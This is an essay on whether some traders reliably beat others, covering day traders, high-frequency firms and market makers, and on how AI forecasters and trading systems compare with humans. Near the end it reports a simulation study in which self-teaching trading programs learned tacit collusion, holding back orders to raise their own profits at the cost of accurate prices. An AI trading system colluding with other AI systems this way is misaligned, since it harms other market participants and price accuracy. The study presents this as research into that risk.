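Simons thought Medallion's profits came from hedge fund managers, while his colleague thought they came from dentists. A stock exchange's records could settle the question, because they show who is on each side of every trade. Several exchanges and regulators have let researchers use such records, so researchers can test whether traders at each level of skill reliably take money from those below.

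### Ranking Taiwan's day traders

*The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006 to study day traders, people who buy and sell the same share on the same day. About 450,000 individuals did this in an average year, and day trading made up 17% of the market's volume.

Day traders are good subjects for a test of skill. Someone who sells a share a few hours after buying it is almost certainly trying to predict its price, whereas a long-term investor may be selling to pay for a house. Day traders also make many bets a year, so their luck averages out faster than a fund manager's.

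The test worked as follows:

1. Take everyone who day traded on at least ten days in a year, and rank them by the Sharpe ratio of their daily returns after costs.
2. Divide them into groups, starting with the top 500.
3. Measure each group's returns in the following year, adjusting for movements in the whole market.
4. Value any position still open at the end of a day at the closing price. Otherwise, traders who sell their winners and keep their losers would look better than they are.

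Costs were high. Sellers paid a tax of 0.3%, and brokers charged between 0.05% and 0.1425% on each purchase or sale.

In the following year, the top 500 traders made an average of $61.30 a day before costs for every $10,000 of positions they opened, and $37.90 after costs at the lowest commission. Traders ranked below 10,000th lost $11.50 before costs and $28.90 after. The table shows the top three groups' results at the highest commission. The last column is estimated from the reported t-statistics, about 3,700 trading days and a bell curve.

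| Rank in the previous year | Daily profit on $10,000, after costs | Days on which the group made money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | $24.10 | 74% |
| 501 to 1,000 | $7.60 | 57% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | $1.10 | 51% |

The top group was ahead on about three days out of four, close to the score of a chess player rated 200 points above their opponent. But luck partly cancels out across 500 people, so any one member's results would have been less steady.

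At the lowest commission, about 4,000 people, or fewer than 1% of all day traders, could expect to make money after costs, and only about 1,000 could at the highest. Around 20% made money in a typical year, so most of the winners were lucky. But someone who made money one year had a 33% chance of doing so the next, compared with 16% for someone who had not.

Heavy trading was a much weaker sign of skill than past profit. The 500 people who had traded the most made $14.40 a day on $10,000 before costs but lost $7.40 after them. Like many of the fund managers Jensen studied, they may have known something, but not enough to cover their trading costs.

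### How the best day traders made money

Kling suggested that Renaissance earns much of its profit by letting other people trade immediately. Barber and colleagues tested this explanation for day traders by separating patient orders, which wait for someone to accept their price, from aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer. Aggressive orders accounted for 64% of trades by the top 500 day traders, compared with 70% for individual investors in general. The traders who relied most on patient orders made $3.80 a day on $10,000 before costs and lost money after costs. So letting others trade immediately was probably not the main source of the best traders' profits.

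The best traders made $65.50 a day on $10,000 around earnings announcements and $58.90 at other times. They also did better in shares of small companies, which are harder to value. This suggests they had better information or reacted to news sooner. Some may have traded illegally on inside information, and the authorities brought 35 insider-trading cases during the period. But the best traders also made money in large companies and outside announcement periods, where inside information should have been less useful.

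The exchange generally matched orders only once or twice every 90 seconds, so they did not win by being a few microseconds faster. Someone who reacted within a minute could still have had an advantage over someone who took ten minutes.

Successful traders were hard to identify in advance. In a sample of more active traders, 18.6% made money after costs in a given year. A trader who scored better than three quarters of the others on every useful predictor, including past profits, had only a 31.4% chance of doing so.

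### Beginners in Brazil

Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019), in *Day Trading for a Living?*, followed everyone who began between 2013 and 2015 to day trade Brazilian stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value rises and falls with the whole market. LeCompte, in *Day Trading a Bust?*, puts the number of beginners at 19,646. According to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job*, 1,551 of them kept trading for 300 days. Of those 1,551, 97% lost money, 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and about 0.5% earned more than a bank teller.

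Finance Magnates reports that roughly 30% of people who traded for a single day made money, compared with 3% of those who lasted more than 300 days. This gap can arise even if practice doesn't make traders worse, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over time while average losses add up. For example, a trader who loses an average of 11 cents a day, with a standard deviation of one dollar, has a 46% chance of being ahead after one day but only a 3% chance after 300 days. The reported one-day figure was lower than 46%, perhaps because people who lost on their first day were more likely to stop.

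Even the most successful trader may not have had any skill. In an earlier version of the study, Chague and colleagues reported that this trader averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days that gives a t-statistic of 310 ÷ (2,560 ÷ √300), or about 2.1. The best of 1,000 unskilled managers would often beat that. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trader, because costs make it harder for an unskilled day trader to profit by luck. Someone else in the group may also have made smaller but steadier profits.

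Taiwan's results look better partly because its day traders included people with years of experience, while the Brazilians were all beginners. The Brazilians also all traded one closely watched price against professionals with fast computers, whereas the best Taiwanese traders could choose among hundreds of shares, including small ones that fewer professionals followed.

### Who gains from individuals' losses

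*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) added up the results of all investors in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999. Trading cost individuals 3.8 percentage points of return a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of the country's gross domestic product. Part of the loss was commissions and taxes, but individuals' trades also lost money before these costs.

Institutions trading in Taiwan gained 1.5 percentage points a year. Foreign institutions took half of those profits, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*. The largest included Fidelity and Schroder, which also run mutual funds in America and Europe.

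Most American funds trail their benchmarks, but professionals from similar firms won consistently in Taiwan, most likely because they had weaker opponents. Individuals did most of the trading there, whereas American fund managers compete mostly with other professionals. The study doesn't compare the same managers in both places, so it can't rule out that the firms sent their best people to Taiwan. Still, it shows that amateurs lose steadily to professionals, as we would expect if markets are a deep contest.

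Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from their aggressive orders, the same kind that earned the best day traders most of their profits. An aggressive order is in effect a bet that you know more than the person who set the price, and most individuals who made that bet were wrong.

### High-frequency firms in Sweden

High-frequency trading firms trade their own money using computers that react to events in a fraction of a second. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 of these firms, using Swedish regulators' records of trades in the shares of 25 large companies from 2010 to 2014.

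The median firm took in 6,990 kronor a day (about $900) from these shares before costs. The firm at the 90th percentile took in 61,354 kronor (about $7,900), and at least a quarter of the firms lost money. Revenue was about as concentrated as if three or four equal firms had shared all of it, and this changed little in five years. Firms that newly entered the market tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner.

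Success also tended to last from month to month. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average the next. The figure for Sharpe ratios was 0.76. Few mutual funds have ever been this consistent.

*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) found a similar pattern in American stock-index futures. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3, about twice Medallion's. High-frequency firms can earn only limited amounts from such small, brief trades, so a higher ratio than Medallion's doesn't make a firm more successful.

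### Why rank matters more than speed

Baron and colleagues measured how quickly each firm could send a new order after someone accepted one of its offers. The fastest firm's response time fell from about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. They also estimated how revenue depended on speed, adjusting for differences in how the firms traded.

| Firm's speed ranking | Estimated revenue a day |
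|---|---|
| Outside the top five | 10,894 kronor |
| In the top five, but not first | 26,345 kronor |
| First | 50,984 kronor |

Response time itself made no clear difference once rank was taken into account. A firm that halved its response time would gain little if its rivals did the same.

Faster firms might have earned more because they were well run and good at forecasting, rather than because they were fast. To check this, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the main Stockholm exchange offered traders faster connections. Three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell. The firms that rose improved more on every measure of performance, though seven firms are too few for a firm conclusion.

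Faster firms earned more in total because they made more trades. They did not reliably earn more per krona traded, which suggests that they were mainly better at reaching opportunities first. There is also some evidence that they chose their trades well. In the ten seconds after the top five firms placed aggressive orders, prices moved in their favor by about 16% more than after other firms' orders. But speed could also explain this, since a firm that reacts sooner catches more of the same price movement.

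The median high-frequency firm made only about 57 cents on every $10,000 it traded. Taiwan's best day traders made roughly fifty times as much on each position before costs, even after adjusting for the two trades needed to open and close it. The gap between buying and selling prices was much larger in Taiwan, so there was more to gain from each correct prediction, and the higher profit doesn't show that the day traders were more skilled.

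### Races for the same trade

Suppose a market maker is offering a British company's shares at £10.00 when the price of stock-index futures jumps in Chicago. The shares are now worth £10.01, but the offer is still open. Other firms send orders to buy at £10.00, and the market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message it handles first wins. Traders call buying at the outdated price latency arbitrage (latency is the delay before a trader's message takes effect).

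Ordinary market records show only successful orders and cancellations, so they leave out the losers of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records covered 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

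Each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute in its shares. The winner most commonly beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put the winner ahead. The races accounted for about 22% of trading in these shares.

The top three firms won about 55% of the races, and the top six won 82%. The top three also had 66% of the losses, which suggests that they led by entering so many races rather than by winning an unusually large share of those they entered. The top six made about 80% of the successful trades against outdated prices, while other traders had posted 58% of those prices. On balance, money therefore flowed from everyone else to the top six, as expected between two levels of skill.

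The average race was worth only about £2. With 537 races a day in each of 100 companies' shares, the total comes to about £27 million a year on this one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth on the order of $5 billion a year. The estimate assumes that other markets resemble London over nine weeks in 2015, so the true figure could be quite different.

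In Kyle's model, ten traders with the same information compete away most of their profit. In a race between high-speed firms, the first to act takes the whole profit, even if all of them see the news at once. Adding competitors lowers each firm's chance of winning but doesn't shrink the winner's profit, so firms have a reason to keep spending on faster equipment even though the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

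Exchanges could remove the reward for being fastest by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together in an auction. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the cost of trading immediately by 17%, because market makers would no longer have to protect themselves against faster rivals.

### What market makers' revenue pays for

Jane Street, an American market maker, had a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report in VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). That is about eight times the estimated worldwide prize of $5 billion a year from races in shares. Even if the prize has grown a good deal since 2015, such races could explain only a fraction of Jane Street's revenue. The firm also trades bonds, options and funds that hold many shares, where fast reactions are only part of the job.

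Net trading revenue is also a poor measure of skill, because some of it is a return on capital. Virtu Financial, a smaller listed market maker, had $704 million in adjusted net trading income in the third quarter of 2026 and $3.4 billion in trading capital, according to Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that rate it would make about $2.8 billion a year. If investors and lenders could expect 10% a year on similar risks elsewhere, capital would account for $340 million of that, or about 12%. Capital is also a condition of entry, since a firm with only $10 million could not do most of Virtu's trades, however good its forecasts were.

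Access to markets is harder to price. In 2015 Virtu spent 9% of its trading revenue on communications and data and another 4% on equipment, according to filings that Baron and colleagues collected. If a rival could match Virtu's speed just by spending that much, competition should have removed most of the profit, so some of the advantage must come from things that are hard to buy, such as experienced engineers and software built up over many years.

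Market makers also profit from knowing whose orders they are filling. Many American brokers send their customers' orders directly to firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, often in return for a payment. Suppose a market maker earns 1 cent a share when it trades with someone who has no special information and loses 2 cents when it trades with someone who does. If 30% of the orders it fills on an exchange come from informed traders, it makes 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 cents a share on average. If only 5% of the orders from a broker's customers are informed, it makes 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 cents. It earns more than eight times as much a share from the broker's customers, though its forecasts are no better. It may have to pass on much of the difference to the brokers and their customers to keep getting the orders.

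These figures don't show how much of Virtu's or Jane Street's revenue would remain if every firm had the same capital, connections and customers. A very steady record doesn't show this either, because steadiness depends on the number of trades as well as on forecasting skill. Virtu reported one losing day out of 1,238, although its chief executive said in 2014 that only 51 to 52% of its trades made money. By Grinold's formula, a firm that is right 51.5% of the time on bets of equal size needs about 11,000 independent bets a day to lose so rarely. A rival with equally good forecasts but a tenth as many bets would lose money on about one day in six.

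### Whether there is one ladder

Account-level records show that some traders reliably take money from others, so markets have more room for skill than the results of mutual funds suggest. But the highest levels of performance in London and Stockholm depend partly on how exchanges handle orders. If the London exchange switched to frequent auctions, its fastest firms would immediately lose much of their advantage, even though they would know as much about British companies as before.

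Taiwan's exchange already matched orders at intervals, and a small group of day traders still beat the others year after year. Persistent differences between traders therefore do not depend on races measured in microseconds. Winning those races also takes some judgment, since about 20% of them lost money when measured one second later, and a firm that chased every price movement would win many trades it did not want.

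High-speed trading firms have little room left to react faster. By 2014 the fastest firm in Sweden needed only about 10 microseconds to respond, so nobody could have beaten it by more than that. Yet a slightly faster rival could have taken much of its revenue. The reward for being the best can therefore be large even near a physical limit.

Ranking all traders on one scale, as the Elo system ranks chess players, is also misleading. High-frequency firms in Sweden took between 11 and 43 cents from other traders for every $10,000 those traders bought or sold. That matters a lot to someone who trades hundreds of times a day, but hardly matters to Buffett, who may hold a share for decades. Virtu would beat him in any race to trade first, but winning every such race would not help it judge what a company will earn in ten years. None of these studies follows the same traders in both high-speed trading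 and long-term investing. The closest evidence is the gap between Medallion's returns and those of Renaissance's slower funds.

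## Whether AI systems find room above the best human traders

Comparing traders cannot show how far the best are from perfect prediction. AI systems might show this if they find errors in prices that people and their current software miss. How much they could earn depends on how predictable prices are and how much money a trader can bet on a prediction before the price moves.

### What perfect foresight would earn

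Suppose a share index moves up or down by 0.7% on an average day. A trader who always knows the direction in advance, and bets all her money on it, multiplies her money by 1.007 every day. After the 252 trading days in a year, she has nearly six times what she started with (1.007^252). A trader who is right 55% of the time wins 0.7% on 55 days out of 100 and loses 0.7% on the other 45, so she gains an average of 0.07% a day.

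| | Right every day | Right on 55% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily gain before costs | 0.70% | 0.07% |
| $100 after a year, before costs | $580 | $119 |
| $100 after a year, if trading costs 0.05% a day | $512 | $105 |

Neither trader could keep this up with a large fortune, because her own orders would move prices. Suppose every $1 billion she bets worsens her average price by 0.1%, counting both the purchase and the later sale. The perfect forecaster then earns the most by betting $3.5 billion a day, which halves her gain to 0.35% and brings in $3.1 billion a year. The trader who is right 55% of the time should bet only $350 million a day, and makes $31 million a year. The perfect forecaster earns ten times as much per dollar and can bet ten times as many dollars, so she makes a hundred times as much in total.

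If the perfect forecaster started with $1 million, she would reach the $3.5 billion limit in less than five years, and her yearly profit would then stop growing. It would probably shrink, because other traders would learn to react to her orders, as the market makers in Kyle's model do.

These calculations put an upper limit on what a forecaster can earn, but they don't show how well anyone can forecast. Nobody can predict a fair coin, but if one decided the index's direction each day, someone who knew every result in advance would still make nearly six times her money, because that gain depends only on how far prices moved.

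We also can't find the limit by testing whether past returns look random. A computer's random-number generator produces numbers that pass strict statistical tests, yet anyone with the formula and the starting number can predict all of them.

### Whether people are already near the limit

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in AI as Normal Technology that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random. Computers have a decisive advantage in chess because they can calculate far more than people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a trained team with simple software can already forecast almost as accurately as is possible.

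The writer Scott Alexander replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that humans are a poor guide to the limit of forecasting skill. Human brains evolved on the savanna, where excelling at the kind of forecasting tested in contests brought no advantage, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were as good at forecasting as anything could be.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had not meant a biological limit. They count tools and training as part of human ability, and they say the irreducible error falls when better data, such as better polls, become available. This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, because if a forecaster who consults an AI still counts as human, a better AI improves human performance too.

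AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees that forecasting leaves little room for improvement, but argues that AI could still far outperform people in most other fields. The author had helped compare prediction markets, where people bet on events, with polls and simple statistical models. The markets were only slightly more accurate on football games, baseball games and film revenues. The author thinks most forecasting questions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly better than people at them. On this view, AI's forecasting results would be no more informative about its abilities in those other fields than its results in Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

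A simple model that nearly matches the experts is a sign that a contest leaves little room for skill. But on a similar test, share prices predicted companies' cash flow a good deal better than the latest accounts did, so the evidence from football and films may not carry over to markets.

Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics mostly argue about events such as elections, and their claims do not directly concern share prices. Some people in online forums, however, treat it as obvious that a superintelligence could have made far more than 20% a year by trading one large company's shares between 2010 and 2020.

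If a share moves 1.2% on an average day, someone who predicts its daily direction correctly 53% of the time makes about 20% a year before costs. Doubling the money every year would take about 61% accuracy. Neither figure sounds superhuman, but nobody has shown that the information needed to reach 61% existed at the time. The forum writers assume that it did, which is the question in dispute.

Forecasting contests and trading also reward accuracy differently. An accurate forecast scores well in a contest even if everyone else gives the same one, but a trader who agrees with the price earns nothing. Yet a trader can make a fortune from an improvement in accuracy too small to matter in a contest. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are close to the limit, AI could still make a great deal of money from the small remaining gap.

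### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

Forecasting contests now provide some evidence on how AI compares with people. The forecasting website Metaculus runs three four-month Metaculus Cups a year, each with about four new questions a week. Scores average accuracy over time, so someone who gets close to the right answer early beats someone who gets there late. Metaculus (2026) told bot developers that bots can enter but cannot win prizes.

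An AI won the cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil, limits on data centers and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, by his own estimate, and spent a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

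The cup's entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and a four-month contest cannot test forecasts of events years ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares cup results to exhibition matches. Luck also matters a lot. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten), Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup but was 40th partway through the summer cup. At that point, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

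In a separate series, Metaculus compares bots with ten professional forecasters. It reports that 173 bots competed on 297 questions in the spring 2026 season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the best bots against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
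|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026, but the difference between the teams was far too small to be statistically significant.

The bots' results improved greatly between mid-2025 and early 2026, then barely changed. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. But the reported p-values imply a standard error of three or four points in each comparison, so the bots could have improved by another five points between spring and summer without anyone being able to tell. Alexander expects another year or two of results to settle the question.

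Ordinary forecasters were not near the limit of forecasting skill. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary ones judged events 60 days ahead.

### From forecasts to profits on Kalshi

Kalshi is a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

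That is a gain of about 55,000 times. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in N chance of multiplying her money by N, however she places them. If a million unskilled people kept betting until they lost everything or matched this gain, we would expect about 18 to succeed. So the total alone doesn't rule out luck, especially since this is one of the best records on the site.

Even if the profit came entirely from skill, it is weak evidence of how much an AI could earn with more money. Alexander asked the developer whether he could multiply his fortune by the same factor again. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him.

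Hindustan Times also reports that FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and early September. The company also claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to rise and fall with the market. Alexander believes the claim, but his source is the company itself, and the result may cover only a short period.

### Machine-learning forecasts of share returns

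In 2020 Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu used machine learning to forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American shares from 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent returns. Their best neural network explained about 0.4% of the variation in returns in years it had not trained on, roughly equivalent to predicting the direction correctly 52% of the time. A strategy of buying the shares with the best forecasts and shorting those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs, more than twice that of a leading conventional method.

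The results are less impressive after counting trading costs and limiting the test to easily traded shares. *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing* (2025) tested similar networks, including Gu, Kelly and Xiu's design, on large American companies. In the period ending in November 2019, none of them earned more after costs than buying and holding, which returned 12.52% a year. When the test continued to December 2021, deeper networks came out slightly ahead.

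Later researchers have tried much larger models, including time-series foundation models, which are networks trained on many kinds of measurements over time in the hope that they can forecast any series. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested several on daily share returns from 94 countries over 34 years and compared them with more conventional methods such as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

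Each strategy bought the shares its model ranked highest, shorted those it ranked lowest, and adjusted its holdings every day. The table gives results for American shares when the models' input covered the previous 512 trading days.

| Model | Return a year before costs | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as its developers released it | 20.2% | 2.92 |
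| Chronos, with further training on financial data | close to zero | 0.07 or less |
| Chronos, trained only on financial data | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, trained on returns and company characteristics from many countries | not given | 7.62 |

A small version of Chronos trained only on financial data did much better than the large general one. Training on other kinds of data was apparently of limited use for ranking shares.

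These Sharpe ratios are up to almost four times Medallion's, but they are calculated before trading costs, while Medallion's is calculated after them. CatBoost's 47% a year is about 0.19% a day, so trading costs can easily use up the whole return if the strategy changes its holdings every day. When Rahimikia and colleagues assumed a cost of 0.4%, every strategy they reported had a negative Sharpe ratio, but at 0.2% some stayed positive.

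CatBoost predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time, close to Medallion's reported 50.75%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that this accuracy is not rare. The ability to make money from it after costs does seem to be rare.

### Whether larger models predict better

The evidence is mixed on whether larger networks forecast better. Gu, Kelly and Xiu found that networks with three hidden layers did best and that adding more layers did not help. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) finds that deeper networks forecast better on new data if they use residual learning, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train.

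Rahimikia and colleagues found that more training data greatly helped some foundation models. Adding foreign shares and company characteristics raised TimesFM's Sharpe ratio by 4.00 at the longest window, but similar additions did not consistently help conventional methods. Artificial data helped TimesFM about as much as the real characteristics did, which suggests that the model benefited more from the amount and variety of data than from additional facts about companies.

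There may not be enough data to continue this for long. *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025) trained models to forecast chaotic mathematical systems, including one first developed as a simplified model of the atmosphere. A model needed exponentially more examples to forecast further ahead with the same modest accuracy. Even 10 billion examples were not enough for the longest horizon, and the researchers found no similar benefit from making the model larger.

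By comparison, 5,000 companies trading for 60 years produce only about 76 million daily returns. Records of individual trades would add much more data, but they would mainly help predict the next few minutes or hours. If markets behave like these chaotic systems, AI should improve faster at short-term trading than at long-term investing.

Strategies that combine many weak signals also need a lot of data. In *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025) calculated how much of its Sharpe ratio a strategy loses on data that weren't used to design it. Strategies that rely on many weak signals lose more than those that rely on a few strong ones, but more training data reduces the loss. Medallion relies on many weak signals, so Renaissance's early lead in collecting price data may have been more valuable than it seemed.

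Some recent AI strategies make money after costs in tests on past data. *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026) describes a system that keeps searching for better network designs as new data arrive. It made 27.5% after costs over the three years from 2022 to 2024, with an alpha of 10 to 11% a year after adjusting for Carhart's factors. The t-statistics were between 2.56 and 2.77, below the 3 that Harvey and his co-authors want for a new factor, and researchers have tried at least as many AI strategies as factors.

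### Language models as traders

A language model can read the news and choose what to buy in a way earlier trading programs could not. The first tests looked impressive, but most were short and covered few companies. TradingAgents, for example, traded three companies' shares for three months.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test of a system called FinMem on four well-known shares between October 2022 and April 2023. They charged an ordinary broker's commission and ran FinMem with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

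| Return over six months | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as first reported | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% |
| FinMem with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% |
| FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% |
| Buying and holding | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% |

Neither rerun came close to the 61.8% first reported for Tesla, and the smaller model did better than the larger one on three of the four shares. ARIMA, a forecasting method from the 1970s, made 44.8% on Microsoft, more than any of the language-model systems. The original Tesla result was already weak evidence, because a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 over half a year gives a t-statistic of only 1.9, and Tesla had the best result of the four shares.

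Li and colleagues then tested such systems on more than 100 companies, including some that later left the stock market, over two decades ending in 2024. Most of the earlier advantage disappeared. The systems were too cautious when the market rose, so they trailed passive investors, and took too much risk when it fell.

A different kind of AI did much better in a Stanford study published in 2025. Ed deHaan and his co-authors had a machine-learning program adjust the holdings of American mutual funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020, using only public information. The program beat 93% of the managers. The average manager's alpha was $2.8 million a quarter, and the researchers estimated that the program earned about $17 million more than that.

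This is evidence that typical managers missed a good deal in public data. But nobody in 1990 had these methods or the computers to run them, so the managers it beat could not have done the same. If many funds had used the program at the time, prices would have adjusted and each fund would have earned much less. Beating 93% of mutual funds also doesn't show that the program would beat the best traders, few of whom run mutual funds.

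### Models that already know what happened

Tests on past prices have an extra problem when the trader is a language model. Suppose someone tells a model trained in 2024 to trade as if it were January 2020, and shows it only news from before that date. Its training data covers the pandemic that followed and the shift to video meetings, so it might buy shares in a video-conferencing company and justify the purchase with an old article about remote work. The choice would look like foresight, but hiding later news from the model does not remove what it learned in training.

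Rahimikia and colleagues avoid this by training a new model for each year, using only data from before that year. Another solution is to test a model only on events after its training data end. Start-ups that build forecasting bots often rerun them on old questions to see which changes help, according to Hindustan Times. The start-ups can trust the results only if the underlying language model's training data did not include the answers.

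Most of the twenty years in Li and colleagues' test came before the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the model could have memorized how well many of the companies did. That should have made it look better than it was, but it still failed to beat simple strategies. This is fairly strong evidence against the trading systems of that generation, though newer models may do better.

Live contests remove the problem, but they have been too short to separate skill from luck. In Alpha Arena, which ran for about 17 days in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max made about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with GPT-5 losing the most. Even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 4 would have an expected t-statistic below 1 over such a short period. The large losses mostly show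 that the models took large risks.

Two other tests from 2025 had language models trade shares. StockBench gave them simulated money to trade shares in 20 large American companies over a four-month period after their training, and most did not beat buying and holding the same shares. LiveTradeBench followed 21 models for 50 days in live markets and found that those with higher scores on a general chatbot ranking did not trade better. If that holds over longer periods, progress in general ability may not quickly produce better traders.

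### Funds that use AI to decide

Returns on clients' money are better evidence than simulations, because a live fund pays actual trading costs and its trades move prices. Bridgewater's AIA Labs fund makes its decisions mainly with machine learning. It gained 11% in 2025 and has raised more than $5 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted by NDTV Profit.

| Fund | Return in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bridgewater Pure Alpha II | 34% |
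| AQR multistrategy | 19.6% |
| D.E. Shaw Composite | 18.5% |
| Bridgewater AIA Labs | 11% |
| Millennium | 10.5% |
| Citadel's flagship fund | 10.2% |

The AI fund's return was respectable but ordinary for the year, and one year is little evidence of skill. If cash earned 4% and the fund's volatility was 10%, its t-statistic would be 0.7. The other funds are also not a purely human benchmark, since firms such as D.E. Shaw and AQR have used computer models for decades. Medallion combines people and machines, so an AI that beat it would outperform earlier computer systems as well as human judgment. People ran the Situational Awareness fund, although it bet on AI companies.

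### What happens when many traders use similar AI

Renaissance kept its methods secret for decades, but any fund can rent the same language models as its rivals. Liang's cheap bot shows how quickly one person can catch up with well-funded companies. In Kyle's model, ten traders with the same information each earn about a seventeenth of what one would earn alone, so the first funds to use a better language model might profit from it only briefly.

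Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked language models whether news headlines published after the models were trained were good or bad for a company's shares. The answers helped predict returns, especially for small companies, and larger models generally did better. But the profits from trading on these predictions fell as more people used language models. This fits the idea that prices came to reflect what the models could infer, though other changes in the market over those years could have contributed.

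AI traders might also compete less than people do. In a 2025 working paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested self-teaching trading programs in a simulated market based on Kyle's model. The programs never communicated and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to hold back their orders, and so made more money than they would have in full competition. Prices became less accurate as a result.

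This happened in two ways. In some simulations, the programs learned that if one of them traded aggressively, the others would soon do the same and everyone's profit would fall. In others, aggressive trades had lost money early on by bad luck, so the programs stopped trying them and never learned that such trades were profitable. This behavior would be harder to sustain in a real market, because a newcomer could take the profits that the existing traders had left. But the simulations show that AI traders could make high profits without predicting well.

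Traders who use the same model are also likely to own the same shares and make the same mistakes. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar computer strategies lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the prices of shares the others owned and forced them to sell too. The funds' strategies had worked for years, and prices largely recovered within days, but funds that had already sold could not get their losses back.
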